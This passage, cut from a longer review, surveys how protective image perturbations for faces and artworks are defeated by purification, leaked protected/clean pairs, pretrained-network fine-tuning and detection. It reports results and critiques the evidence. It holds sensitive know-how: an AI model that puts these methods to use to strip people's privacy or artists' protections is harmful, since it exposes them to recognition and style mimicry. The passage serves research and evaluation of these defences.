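with $\lambda(a)$ a weight. The second term inside the norm is the direction in which $x_a$ becomes more probable once both ends are known. The exploiter can compute it for the leaked pairs, but the network $s_\theta$ receives only the protected end and has to infer the rest. To clean a new protected picture, the exploiter starts at $a=1$ and follows the network's estimates back to $a=0$ in 40 steps.

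The network receives the protected picture as input at every step, so it never needs to rebuild details such as fur or wheel hubs from a noisy copy. BridgePure was the only purifier in the comparison whose cleaned pictures were closer to the originals than the protected pictures were.

### Results with a few hundred pairs

The main test protects 40,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures in nine ways and draws the pairs from the other 10,000. Two of the nine methods, DC and GUE, have not been described yet. DC is an early method that makes the perturbations with an autoencoder, and GUE treats protection as a game between a perturbation generator and a classifier. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 in per cent. Training on clean data gives 94.0. "Best earlier purifier" is the highest accuracy reached with AVATAR, D-VAE or the guided method of Jiang and colleagues.

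| Protection | Unpurified | Best earlier purifier | 500 pairs | 1,000 pairs | 4,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMN | 23.8 | 90.7 | 93.6 | 93.7 | 93.9 |
| REMN | 21.0 | 90.4 | 84.3 | 92.7 | 93.5 |
| TAP | 9.5 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 87.6 | 92.9 |
| LSP | 13.9 | 91.2 | 93.8 | 93.8 | 93.9 |
| AR | 13.5 | 92.1 | 93.9 | 92.5 | 93.6 |
| NTGA | 12.9 | 91.6 | 94.1 | 93.9 | 93.9 |
| OPS | 13.7 | 89.5 | 93.3 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
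| DC | 15.1 | 91.6 | 93.8 | 93.8 | 93.8 |
| GUE | 12.8 | 90.8 | 93.7 | 93.8 | 93.8 |

With 500 pairs, BridgePure beats every earlier purifier on seven of the nine protections and recovers nearly all the lost accuracy. It trails on REMN and TAP, and needs 4,000 pairs to lead on all nine. It needs far less outside data than AVATAR or the guided method, and it works on OPS, where the guided method failed, because the pairs contain the change that has to be reversed.

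On CIFAR-100, where clean training gives 74.3%, 500 pairs gave higher accuracy than the earlier purifiers on six protections and lower accuracy on AR, REMN and TAP. With 4,000 pairs, accuracy was between 71.0% and 74.6% on all nine. Leaked pairs also worked on larger pictures, where AVATAR struggled. On the ImageNet pictures that ordinary diffusion purification had only partly restored, 500 pairs brought EMN to 65.9% and LSP to 65.7%, close to the 66.2% for clean training. TAP reached 62.8%, less than a point above purification.

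The CIFAR figures are the best results from four settings, which use two levels of randomness in the cleaning steps, each with or without a little noise added to the protected pictures first. Wang, Lu and colleagues chose the best setting by test accuracy and describe the result as the worst-case damage. Accuracy on AR fell from 93.9% to 92.5% when the number of pairs doubled, so chance in training the bridge probably shifts accuracy by a point or so.

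Mixing protection methods doesn't stop an attacker who has leaked pairs. When the researchers applied one of five protections at random to each CIFAR-10 picture, the protection was weak even before the attack, and a model trained on the pictures reached 61.6% accuracy. With 250 leaked pairs from the mixture, accuracy rose to 93.0%.

### How close the pairs must be to the protected pictures

Wang, Lu and colleagues tested CIFAR-100 pairs on protected CIFAR-10 and found that pairs have to match the protected data closely. The table compares their results, with TAP and AR added, to those of AVATAR with a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-100, although the two papers used different training recipes.

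| Outside data, used on CIFAR-10 | EMN | REMN | TAP | LSP | AR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 pairs from CIFAR-10 | 93.9 | 93.5 | 92.9 | 93.9 | 93.6 |
| 4,000 pairs from CIFAR-100 | 63.9 | 30.2 | 78.2 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Diffusion model trained on CIFAR-100 (Dolatabadi and colleagues) | 87.8 | 85.8 | 86.6 | 79.5 | 88.6 |

In the table, mismatched pairs beat the general denoiser only on LSP. They also worked on OPS (93.4%), which, like LSP, has a regular pattern. Results were worse in the reverse direction, where pairs from CIFAR-10 gave between 13.7% and 58.2% accuracy on protected CIFAR-100.

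These runs used a single setting instead of the best of four, and it was not the most favourable one for REMN, TAP or AR, so they may understate what mismatched pairs can do. The researchers made the perturbations separately for each dataset, so training a bridge on CIFAR-100 changes both the images and the perturbations. The experiment doesn't show which change causes the failure. Pairs made with the wrong protection also transferred poorly in the classification tests, which suggests that the perturbations matter a good deal.

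The same question applies to the matched results. EMN and REMN adjust their noise to a whole set of pictures at once, so running the tool again on a new set may produce a different kind of noise. To keep the noise consistent, Wang, Lu and colleagues protected the 40,000 pictures and the 10,000 reserve pictures together and took the pairs from the reserve. They acknowledge that this may leak slightly more than a real exploiter could get. They then checked three protections in the realistic order, making the protection from the 40,000 pictures alone and applying it to the reserve afterwards. With 500 pairs, accuracy was 94.0% for EMN, 93.0% for OPS and 80.2% for TAP, and with 4,000 pairs TAP reached 93.1%. But this check used an EMN variant that shares one pattern across each category, which is easier to undo, and it didn't cover REMN or EMN with separate noise for each picture. For those two,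 the headline figures come from pairs in the protector's own batch, and nobody has shown the same for pairs that the exploiter makes later.

### Pairs for a few categories only

An exploiter may care about only a few categories, or may have clean pictures only of those. Wang, Lu and colleagues tested this on LSP-protected CIFAR-100 with pairs from 10 or 20 randomly chosen categories. Five pairs per category were enough to raise accuracy on those categories above that of a network trained on clean data.

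A plausible reason the leaked categories do better than under clean training is that the network learns real features for them and mostly shortcuts for the others. Clean test pictures contain no shortcuts, so the network will tend to assign them to the leaked categories, at the expense of the rest. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the pictures were restored, but it does show that fifty pairs in total can make ten chosen categories learnable.

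LSP is also the easiest case because its pattern is regular. On CIFAR-10, 100 pairs brought accuracy on LSP to 93%. The 500-pair experiment on CIFAR-100 provides an average of five pairs per category, and accuracy there reached only 66.5% on REMN and 62.8% on TAP. Someone with a small number of old photographs online may therefore keep more protection with REMN or TAP than with LSP.

### Pairs compared with extra clean pictures

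An exploiter with unprotected pictures could skip the bridge and add them directly to the training set. The researchers compared the two approaches using the same number of pictures for each. The figures are averages over the nine protections.

| Use of the unprotected pictures | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 added to the training set | 49.3 | 24.0 |
| 500 turned into pairs | 91.9 | 70.3 |
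| 4,000 added to the training set | 80.3 | 49.6 |
| 4,000 turned into pairs | 93.7 | 73.4 |

Turning 500 pictures into pairs helped more than adding 4,000, and this held for each protection separately as well as on average.

This is the best experimental answer so far to the objection that an exploiter with similar data doesn't need the protected data. Fifty clean pictures per category are too few to train a good classifier on CIFAR-10. Used as pairs, they made 40,000 protected pictures almost as useful for training as clean ones, so nearly all of the final accuracy came from the protected set. The paper doesn't report the accuracy of a network trained on the unprotected pictures alone, which would be a better baseline for the objection. But Huang and colleagues' network reached only 84.30% when trained on 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 pictures, more than twice as many as the largest set of pairs,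 so that baseline would almost certainly fall well short of 93%.

The objection still holds for common subjects, since anyone who can find 500 matching photographs can usually find 50,000. Pairs matter when the supply of clean data is small and fixed. A person may have thirty old portraits online and hundreds of protected ones, or an artist may have published early work before using a protection tool. The exploiter can't collect more clean data in these cases, but a few pairs may make the remaining protected images usable for training.

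### Limiting who can make pairs

Wang, Lu and colleagues have told several tool providers about the weakness and suggest some countermeasures, which they have not tested. Providers could build secret parameters or random seeds into the protection so that an outsider's copy of the tool produces different perturbations. They could also keep the tool on their own servers and require users to prove that they own what they upload. For artists, the researchers suggest a register of verified styles, in which each style would belong to only one user and users could protect only work in their own style.

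The experiments give mixed evidence on whether secret seeds would help. The poor transfer between different protections suggests that a private variant could help. But LSP draws its patterns at random, and a bridge trained on CIFAR-100 pairs still removed them from CIFAR-10. A secret seed probably helps only if it changes the kind of perturbation, not just the pattern. Moving the tool to a server would also require users to give a company their unprotected pictures, and perhaps proof of identity, which is a lot to ask of people concerned about privacy.

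Users could post fewer unprotected pictures or release decoys that spoil the exploiter's training data. Posting fewer is sound advice, but it does nothing about pictures that are already public. Decoys would have to pass for genuine clean pictures of the same subject, and the authors don't explain how to make them.

### Starting from a network trained elsewhere

People often build image classifiers by fine-tuning a network pretrained on a large dataset such as ImageNet, after replacing its last layer with one for their own categories. Most tests of unlearnable examples instead start from random weights. Li, Xu and colleagues (*When Priors Backfire*, 2026) fine-tuned pretrained networks on protected data and found that much of the protection disappeared.

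The shortcut account may explain this. A network with random weights has no detectors for ears, wheels or the perturbation, and the perturbation is much easier to learn. A pretrained network already responds to ears and wheels, so it can connect them to the label quickly, and the perturbation loses its advantage. Li and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by replacing the pretrained layers of a ResNet-18 with random ones, a group at a time, and accuracy on protected data fell with each replacement. They also found that, during training on EMN pictures, the weights of a network trained from scratch hardly changed, while those of a pretrained network moved about as far as they did on clean pictures. Large weight changes don't prove that a network is learning the right thing, but the pretrained network's accuracy on clean test pictures rose together with its accuracy on the protected training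 pictures, which supports this reading.

The table shows results for a ResNet-18 with all its layers trainable. TUE is a method related to EMN and designed to transfer between datasets. 14A is a generator that relies on CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. BAIT is Li and colleagues' own protection.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10, from scratch | CIFAR-10, pretrained on ImageNet | CIFAR-100, pretrained on ImageNet |
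|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | not given | 84.1 | 55.7 |
| EMN | 16.4 | 61.8 | 55.5 |
| REMN | 15.2 | 74.5 | 55.2 |
| TUE | 10.7 | 82.7 | 55.2 |
| LSP | 13.5 | 54.2 | 37.0 |
| GUE | 13.3 | 23.2 | 54.1 |
| 14A | 41.3 | 65.7 | 33.7 |
| BAIT | 10.2 | 14.4 | 20.8 |

On CIFAR-100, training on EMN, REMN and TUE images gave accuracy within one percentage point of training on clean images. On CIFAR-10 the damage varied, and GUE's protection remained largely effective.

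Fine-tuning on clean CIFAR-10 gave 84.1%, about ten points below what a ResNet-18 trained from scratch reaches in other papers, and the gap on CIFAR-100 is nearly twenty points. In Dolatabadi and colleagues' tests, compressing EMN pictures with JPEG and training from scratch gave 84.7%, far above the 61.8% here. So fine-tuning weakens the shortcut's effect, but it isn't yet a good way to exploit protected CIFAR data. Stronger networks do better. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned vision transformers, a newer type of network, and one or more of them stayed above 90% on TUE-protected CIFAR-10 and above 80% on GUE-protected CIFAR-100.

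### Freezing the early layers

An exploiter can strengthen the effect by freezing some pretrained layers during fine-tuning. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* tested this on the four blocks of a ResNet-18. With the first two blocks frozen, accuracy on protected CIFAR-10 was 79.3% for AR, 67.1% for NTGA, 64.9% for EMN, 45.8% for REMN and 43.2% for LSP, compared with 90.5% for clean pictures. With the last two frozen instead, accuracy was 12.4% for AR and 14.0% for LSP, so the benefit evidently comes mostly from freezing the early layers.

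The paper calls this semantic filtering. Early layers trained on natural photographs respond mainly to slow changes across a picture, and most perturbations carry relatively more of their energy in fine detail. The researchers compared a frozen network's early features for clean and protected versions of the same picture and found similarities above 0.98, where 1 means identical direction. A perturbation that hardly changes the early features can't reach the later layers, where training still takes place. AR, the grainiest of these patterns, lost the most protection and LSP the least, as expected from this explanation. EMN fits less well, since Wang, Hu and colleagues class it as low-frequency and it still lost much of its effect.

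Li and colleagues saw something similar with GUE, where accuracy jumped when they froze the first layer. That explains why GUE's protection looks strong in their main table, with accuracy at 23.2%, but accuracy reached 55.3% in the other paper, where the exploiter froze early layers by default.

### How similar the pretraining data must be

Li and colleagues also started from networks pretrained on smaller datasets. The figures are for protected CIFAR-10.

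| Pretrained on | EMN | REMN | TUE | LSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 61.8 | 74.5 | 82.7 | 54.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.6 | 60.9 | 82.3 | 60.6 |
| SVHN | 28.3 | 37.9 | 49.0 | 38.5 |

Pretraining on house numbers helped far less than pretraining on photographs of objects, although house numbers had been almost good enough for purifying CIFAR-10. A pretrained classifier has to provide features that distinguish a frog from a truck, and training on digits doesn't produce them.

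The pattern isn't entirely consistent. For EMN on protected CIFAR-100, the SVHN network reached 62.6% and the CIFAR-10 network only 33.7%. The comparison also lacks clean accuracies for these starting points, so some of the differences may reflect how good each network already was.

The pretraining pictures need not show the same subjects as the protected ones. Because ImageNet covers many of the things in CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues chose two sets of 100 ImageNet categories with none in common, pretrained on one and fine-tuned on protected pictures from the other. Accuracy was between 52% and 59% for EMN, REMN, TUE and LSP. However, they had optimised their own perturbations on CIFAR-10 for this test, and the paper doesn't report accuracy for training from scratch in this setting, so the protection may already have been weak.

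When only part of the data is protected, pretraining also makes protection less effective at keeping those pictures from contributing to the model. With 80% of CIFAR-10 protected, a pretrained network reached 73.9% accuracy when trained on the clean fifth alone. Adding the protected pictures raised this to 80.5% for EMN and 83.0% for TUE, compared with 84.1% when every picture was clean. The protected pictures therefore provided most of the gain that clean ones would have. In Huang and colleagues' test, which trained a network from scratch, the protected pictures added only about two and a half points.

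### Protections that account for pretraining

Making the perturbations against a pretrained network helps less than one would expect. Li and colleagues remade EMN, REMN and TUE with an ImageNet-pretrained stand-in network. REMN's protection improved, lowering accuracy from 74.5% to 56.1%, while EMN and TUE barely changed. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* found that perturbations tuned to one set of ImageNet weights held accuracy to about 28% when the exploiter used those weights. Accuracy was 45% or more on networks with other weights, and a protector can't know which network an exploiter will download.

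BAIT trains the perturbation to overrule the picture. Each category $c$ has its own perturbation $\delta_c$, and the protector solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f_{\theta^*}(x+\delta_c),\,c\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta_y),\,y\big),\qquad c\neq y .$$

The second part imitates the exploiter by fine-tuning a pretrained network on pictures that carry their own category's perturbation. The first part then puts the wrong perturbation on each picture, such as the truck pattern on a dog, and adjusts the pattern until the network classifies the picture as a truck. If a perturbation can override the visible features of a dog, a network trained on it has little need to use those features. The wrong categories get harder over three stages, starting with the one the network most easily confuses with the true category, then random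 ones, and finally the least similar. The first stage alone left accuracy at 23.7% on CIFAR-10, and all three lowered it to 14.4%.

BAIT also held accuracy to 20.6% with a network pretrained on CIFAR-100 and 9.8% with one pretrained on SVHN. It may be vulnerable because it uses one pattern per category, which averaging can recover. Li and colleagues did not test averaging or diffusion purification, but they did test JPEG compression. BAIT kept accuracy at 27.5% or below until the quality setting reached 10, the lowest they tried, where accuracy rose to 68.1%. They discount this result because the pictures are then visibly damaged, but that wouldn't deter an exploiter, since fine-tuning on clean pictures compressed that hard still gave 74.0%.

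*Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* responds by designing noise that can get past the early layers. While making the noise, the protector adds a penalty that keeps the stand-in network's early features for protected pictures close to a reference network's features for clean ones. The penalty compares which feature channels tend to respond together, a common measure of texture. Against networks with frozen early layers from ImageNet, this held accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 33.0%, compared with 46.9% for LSP and 65.2% for EMN. An exploiter who controls the pretraining can weaken the protection by training the early layers to recognise categories on their own, which makes them filter out more of the noise. At the strongest setting, accuracy rose to 55.3% on the new protection and 80.6% on EMN.

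### What each route asks of the exploiter

The two routes suit different people. To make pairs, the exploiter has to suspect that pictures carry a perturbation, identify the tool, still have access to it, and own clean pictures from the same source. Training the bridge took Wang, Lu and colleagues about 22 hours on one graphics processor, after which it can clean any number of pictures. This route suits someone who wants the work of one artist or the face of one person, and Wang, Lu and colleagues extended their tests to both. It is a poor fit for a company that scrapes the whole web, where dozens of protections are mixed in at low rates.

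An exploiter who fine-tunes a pretrained network doesn't need clean pictures, the protection tool or even awareness of the protection, because whoever trained the network supplied the outside data. The threat definition in *SoK: Unlearnability and Unlearning for Model Dememorization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the exploiter choose the network, its starting weights and the training procedure. By that definition, testing a protection only on networks trained from random weights leaves out an advantage that exploiters commonly have.

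| | Leaked pairs | Pretrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures the exploiter must hold | about 500 to 4,000 in the CIFAR tests | none |
| Closeness to the protected data | same source, except for very regular patterns | photographs of objects; house numbers help much less |
| Access to the protection tool | needed | not needed |
| Knowledge that pictures are protected | needed | not needed |
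| EMN on CIFAR-10, with clean result in the same tests | 93.6% with 500 pairs (94.0%) | 61.8% (84.1%) |

An exploiter can also combine the approaches. Li and colleagues' JPEG tests come closest to this. On pictures compressed at quality 10, a pretrained network reached 74.5% for EMN and 75.3% for REMN, slightly more than the 74.0% it reached for clean pictures.

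## Tests on faces and on tools the public uses

Most of the experiments so far used small pictures of animals, vehicles and house numbers, which few people have any reason to protect. Most published tests suggest that purified faces can still be told apart, even though recognising individuals depends on the kind of fine detail that purification partly lost on CIFAR-100.

### Purifying pictures of particular people

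Dolatabadi and colleagues picked 50 of the 10,572 people in WebFace at random and perturbed their pictures, leaving everyone else's clean. They tried EMN, REMN, TAP and LSP at a budget of 16/255, twice the usual one. Then they trained a face classifier on 80% of each person's pictures and tested it on the rest, with and without purification. For purification, they used a diffusion model already trained on CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. The model works on pictures of 256 by 256 pixels and WebFace pictures are 112 by 112, so they enlarged each picture, purified it at step 100 and shrank it again.

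Purification restored recognition of the protected people for EMN, REMN and TAP, but not for LSP. Dolatabadi and colleagues suggest this was because the diffusion model suited the task poorly, mainly in picture size, and because LSP's large patches left a noticeable pattern on the face at this budget. They don't count the LSP result as a success for imperceptible protection, since people might not want to post such pictures.

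Famous people can appear in both collections, so the diffusion model might have memorised some of them. The researchers found that 8 of the 50 protected people were also in CelebA-HQ. Accuracy did not drop much when they left them out, so the exploiter doesn't seem to need outside pictures of the same person. It is less clear how much the portraits contributed. Enlarging and shrinking a picture smooths it, which could weaken a grainy perturbation such as TAP's, and the experiment has no run with resizing alone.

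Wang, Lu and colleagues give exact figures for a smaller group, the 100 people with the most pictures in WebFace. They protected 25,000 of these people's pictures, an average of 250 per person. They then purified the pictures with a diffusion model trained on CelebA, keeping the best of four noise levels, and also tried BridgePure, which learns from leaked pairs. The table shows the percentage of clean test pictures in which a ResNet-18 then named the right person.

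| Training pictures | EMN | LSP | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected, no countermeasure | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Purified with the CelebA model | 86.5 | 78.0 | 79.6 |
| BridgePure, 500 pairs | 87.8 | 87.8 | 82.5 |
| BridgePure, 4,000 pairs | 87.6 | 87.6 | 87.5 |
| Clean pictures | 87.8 | 87.8 | 87.8 |

The CelebA model, trained on other people's faces, was enough to make the people in the protected pictures recognisable again. It closed 98% of the gap between protected and clean accuracy for EMN, 89% for LSP and 90% for TAP. On these researchers' ImageNet pictures, the same kind of purification closed less of the gap for EMN (81%) and LSP (75%) and about the same for TAP (91%), even though that diffusion model had trained on ImageNet itself. Faces are probably easier to model because they resemble one another far more than ImageNet's photographs do. The face pictures are also smaller.

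LSP failed here but worked in the test by Dolatabadi and colleagues. The most likely reason is a difference in the strength of the perturbation. Wang, Lu and colleagues limited its overall size, while Dolatabadi and colleagues let it change each colour value by up to 16 levels.

The BridgePure rows matter less for privacy than they first appear to, because the pairs show the same 100 people. An exploiter with 500 pairs already has about five clean, named pictures of each person, which is enough to enrol them in an ordinary recognition system without using the protected pictures.

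### Fawkes and LowKey

Both tests used a classifier trained with one category per person, whereas real systems usually match a new face against stored reference pictures. Such a system keeps a list of numbers for each reference picture. Fawkes and LowKey are meant to alter a portrait so that its list is far from the one an unaltered picture of the person would produce, and a later, unaltered photograph then matches somebody else. Their designers compute the alteration using a few public recognition networks and rely on it working on others too.

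Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested both tools on FaceScrub, a set of over 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. In each run, one celebrity played the user and perturbed all the pictures they had "posted", 70% of the total, at the tool's strongest setting. The remaining 30% served as new photographs from a camera or a stalker. The exploiter used a ready-made network $g$ and gave each new picture $x$ the name on the closest stored picture:

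$$\hat y(x)=y_k,\qquad k=\arg\min_i\ \|g(x)-g(x_i)\|_2 .$$

Here $x_i$ is a stored picture and $y_i$ its name. The researchers repeated every run with 20 different users. The tools work against an exploiter who does nothing to counter them. With a network trained on WebFace, the system misidentified protected users 55% to 77% of the time, depending on the tool, and unprotected users 8% of the time.

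The exploiter's simplest answer is to run other people's portraits through the tools. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used pictures of 265 other celebrities as the public data and fine-tuned the network to name each person correctly from both versions of every picture:

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\ell\big(f_\theta(P(x)),y\big)\Big],$$

where $P$ is the protection tool. They needed only 500 training steps of 32 pictures each, although they started from a network that Fawkes's own designers had already trained to resist perturbations. The protected users' error rate fell to the average for everyone else. The network also resisted the tools on PubFig, a collection of 150 celebrities that played no part in the fine-tuning.

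This method uses similar data differently from purification, because it leaves the perturbation in the picture and trains the network to ignore it. The exploiter needs clean faces and access to the tool, but no clean picture of the target. Like BridgePure, the method relies on pairs. Its pairs worked even though they came from different people, whereas BridgePure did badly against EMN on CIFAR-10 when its pairs came from CIFAR-100. This may be because Fawkes and LowKey apply the same public procedure to every portrait, while EMN fits its noise to a whole dataset.

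Exploiters who don't know about the tools can also defeat them by switching to a newer network. "Works" in the next table means that the perturbation caused many errors.

| Exploiter's network | Fawkes 0.3 (July 2020) | Fawkes 1.0 (April 2021) | LowKey (January 2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace network | works | works | works |
| FaceNet, VGG-Face, ArcFace | fails | works | works |
| MagFace (March 2021) | fails | fails | works |
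| CLIP, fine-tuned on faces | fails | fails | mostly fails |
| WebFace network, fine-tuned on pairs | fails | fails | fails |

The first version of Fawkes worked only against the network its designers had targeted, and the updated version failed against MagFace, which had appeared a month before the update.

LowKey protected its users better. It worked against MagFace, and building a network that defeated it took some engineering. CLIP, as published, named the right celebrity 83% of the time, and LowKey raised its error rate only to 29%. Fine-tuning CLIP on faces raised its accuracy above 95% but removed most of its resistance to LowKey. The researchers recovered that resistance by averaging the two sets of weights, with 60% from the fine-tuned network and 40% from the original. This mixture reached 92% accuracy and misidentified LowKey's users 16% of the time, so LowKey still doubled the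 error rate. The researchers also seem to have chosen the 60% by looking at accuracy and resistance together, which an exploiter unaware of LowKey could not do. The evidence that exploiters need only wait is therefore weaker for LowKey than the paper's summary suggests.

Updating a tool does little for a user whose older pictures are already online. Fawkes 1.0 fooled one network, Celeb1M, every time when all of a user's pictures carried its perturbation. When half the pictures carried the old version's perturbation and half the new one's, the error rate fell to 6%. The old perturbation didn't fool Celeb1M, so those pictures gave it correct entries to match. A single unperturbed picture among many perturbed ones undermined the protection for the same reason, since a recognition system that compares faces this way needs only one good entry per person. That picture might come from a friend's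 account, where the user can't perturb it.

An exploiter can also try to detect the perturbations. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained a small network on perturbed and clean pictures of 25 people, then tested it on 20 others. It detected 99.8% of the pictures perturbed by LowKey or by Fawkes at full strength, and 99.8% of the pictures it flagged were perturbed. A detector trained only on Fawkes caught LowKey almost as well, but one trained only on LowKey missed more than half of Fawkes's pictures. Detection helps an exploiter who also has clean pictures of the person and can discard the perturbed ones. If every picture is perturbed, discarding them leaves the exploiter with no pictures of that person, which is what the user wanted.

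Recognition may have been easier in these experiments than on the open web, because the pictures were clean, well labelled and already cropped to the face, and only one person at a time used a tool. On the other hand, the researchers counted only the top match, which could understate the risk, since the police might be content with a list of 50 candidates that includes the right person.

### From faces to paintings

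According to Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist*, the artist Van Deun found Fawkes while looking for a way to protect photographs of herself, and she wrote to its creators at the University of Chicago to ask whether it could also protect her art. Her question led the laboratory to build Glaze, which is meant to stop forgers who fine-tune an image generator on a few of an artist's pictures and then use it to make new ones.

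Generators such as Stable Diffusion first compress each picture with an encoder. Glaze and a similar tool, Mist, alter a painting so that its compressed form corresponds to a picture in a different style. Anti-DreamBooth, built to stop people from faking pictures of a particular person, instead makes the generator's denoising step fail on the protected picture. According to the LightShed project page, Nightshade, from the same laboratory as Glaze, causes a model to associate an artist's style with unrelated concepts, so it is meant to damage the model as well as protect the picture.

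Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth on pictures by ten artists, five historical and five contemporary. They assumed that a forger has only protected pictures, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 per artist. Their best countermeasure, noisy upscaling, is in effect a form of purification. It adds random noise to each picture and then runs a publicly downloadable upscaler, a diffusion model that enlarges pictures. Because this upscaler was trained on noisy pictures, it removes the noise and redraws the detail.

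The researchers used human judges to measure success because automatic scores of style are unreliable. For each artist, they generated pictures from ten prompts, such as "a shoe", once using the protected art and once using the unprotected art. Five paid online workers per prompt chose the better picture, in separate questions about style and quality. Protection made no difference if the workers chose the picture based on protected art half the time, and worked perfectly if they never chose it.

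Noisy upscaling reached a median above 40% for each of the three tools. It scored 42.2% for the historical artists and 43.5% for the contemporary ones, whose work probably made up little of the generator's training data. So the outside data did not need to include the artist's own style, although purification had seemed likely to struggle with style.

Glaze also performed poorly against a forger who used no countermeasures. Using a standard fine-tuning script, the researchers produced forgeries that workers preferred 30% of the time. They calculate that Glaze's original evaluation implied at most 10%, and they attribute the gap to small differences between the two scripts. They also report that choosing the best of four countermeasures for each picture beat mimicry from unprotected art, but this comparison gave the forger four attempts on protected art and only one on unprotected art.

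The study's main weakness is that its judges were online workers with no particular training. Most artists the researchers approached were reluctant to join a study that might show the tools' limits. The researchers answer that untrained people may be an artist's customers. The study also covered only ten artists, and protection varied a lot among them.

The Glaze team accepted part of this, confirming in their own tests that noisy upscaling removed much of the first version's protection and had some effect on version 2.0. But they argued that it also lowers image quality, because the model replaces many of the artist's pixels with estimates. By their account, flat and smooth styles are the most vulnerable, while textured art, faces and high-contrast pictures lose the detail that a forger wants to copy. They later noted that the researchers' own code produces better pictures than the version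 the team had first built.

The workers' answers about style were very similar to their answers about quality, which is evidence against a large hidden loss of style on average. But results varied widely between the ten artists, so the average could hide a heavy loss for a few, and the Glaze team's point could still hold. A test with many textured styles and trained judges would help to settle the question.

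### Glaze 2.1 and leaked paintings

BridgePure's test on art used Mist and Glaze 2.1, a version the Glaze team had released with changes aimed at noisy upscaling. Wang, Lu and colleagues gave the exploiter 5 or 10 unprotected paintings by one artist, who had agreed to the experiment. They ran these through the public tools and cut 1,000 random pairs of matching protected and unprotected crops. After training on the pairs, BridgePure cleaned 20 protected paintings, and the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on them. The generator's pictures no longer showed the irregular patterns from Glaze or the block-like ones from Mist that appeared without cleaning.

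In the same comparison, noisy upscaling left visible patterns on the protected paintings, so the update may have helped against the countermeasure it targeted. Both findings are based on sample pictures from a single artist, with no panel of judges. A forger with 5 or 10 unprotected paintings might also get a fair imitation by fine-tuning on those alone, so that is the right baseline for judging what the cleaned paintings add. *Glaze* (2023), which introduced the tool, acknowledges that older, unprotected work is enough to mimic some artists' styles.

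### Detecting and removing Nightshade

Noisy upscaling works the same way whichever tool an artist used, whereas *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) learns what each tool adds. The researchers protected pictures with the public tools and trained a model on the resulting perturbations. LightShed first detects whether a picture carries a perturbation, then estimates it and removes it. It detected 99.98% of the Nightshade pictures and flagged no clean ones. The researchers report that it also works against Glaze and that one model can recognise several tools' perturbations.

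An exploiter who can pick out the protected pictures doesn't have to purify the clean ones. Detection also weakens Nightshade as a deterrent, because a scraper can filter out the protected pictures and lose a few paintings without damaging the model. But filtering is a good result for an artist who only wants their work left out of training. The greater threat to that artist is the removal step, which lets the scraper train on the painting.

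LightShed's code is available only on request, for research. This slows down a casual user but not a company that can rebuild the tool from the published method.

### What the makers offer and promise in 2026

Artists use these tools widely. University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* puts the combined downloads of Glaze and Nightshade at almost nine million. Glaze alone had about 740,000 by June 2023. In May 2026, the newest build on the Nightshade (2024) download page was still version 1.0.2, an April 2024 fix for Mac computers, so the published version predates LightShed, which appeared in August 2025. The page advises artists who fear mimicry not to post pictures protected by Nightshade alone, and to apply Nightshade first and Glaze second, though it warns that the marks may then be more visible. It also promises a single tool combining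 the two, which had not yet appeared there.

The makers promise less for art than they once did for faces. *Glaze* says that the tool is not a permanent solution and that future methods could defeat it. In a 2024 reply, the Glaze team says its protection will probably not be perfect. The download figures don't show how many users have read these statements.

The remaining disagreement is about how useful an imperfect tool is. The Glaze team compare theirs to virus scanners and spam filters, which help people although none is future-proof, and say that artists will update their tools and protect their pictures again. The comparison is imperfect because an updated virus scanner protects the whole computer, while an updated Glaze does nothing for copies already taken, as the half-updated Fawkes pictures showed with faces. The team's argument is stronger for new work, where artists gain from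 each update.

There is little evidence that exploiters remove perturbations. The best comes from *Glaze*, which describes countermeasures that appeared after the tool's release. One repeatedly applied a bilateral filter, which smooths a picture while keeping its edges, to strip out the perturbation. *Glaze* reports that this did not defeat the tool. So some people do try, at least with paintings, but this is not evidence about companies that collect pictures by the million, which have no reason to publish how they clean their data. Zhang and colleagues likewise find that evidence from outside controlled benchmarks is scarce for protective tools in general.

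### From curated tests to scraping at scale

The face tests cover between 100 and about 10,000 people, but a scraper may hold pictures of many millions. The more people a system stores, the more likely it is to match a new photograph to the wrong person. Purification leaves small errors in every picture, which may do little harm among 100 people but could matter more among millions. Clean pictures also get harder to match as the number of people grows, so only a test with far more people can show whether protected users would be harder to identify than unprotected ones.

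The people in these tests were also unusually well photographed. WebFace's 100 most photographed people had hundreds of pictures each, and the FaceScrub users had about 66 training pictures on average. Someone with six portraits online gives a classifier much less to learn from. Fame may also help the exploiter, since public recognition networks often train on celebrity photos and may have been trained on some of the people in the test. These tests give little evidence of how well the countermeasures work on a private person with a few badly lit snapshots.

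Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also assume that the scraper knows whose face each picture shows, but on social media the name attached to a picture may belong to the photographer or to someone else in the group. Wrong names would make everyone harder to recognize, whether or not their pictures were protected. The tests train on pictures straight from the tool, whereas many platforms compress uploads. Compression would probably weaken the perturbations, as JPEG did on CIFAR-10, even if nobody tried to remove them.

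Computing time is easier to estimate. Wang, Lu and colleagues needed 165 seconds to purify 64 ImageNet pictures on one A100, a powerful graphics processor, at the lightest noise level they tried. At that speed, a billion pictures would take one processor about 82 years. They would take 1,000 processors about a month, which a large company could afford but a hobbyist could not.

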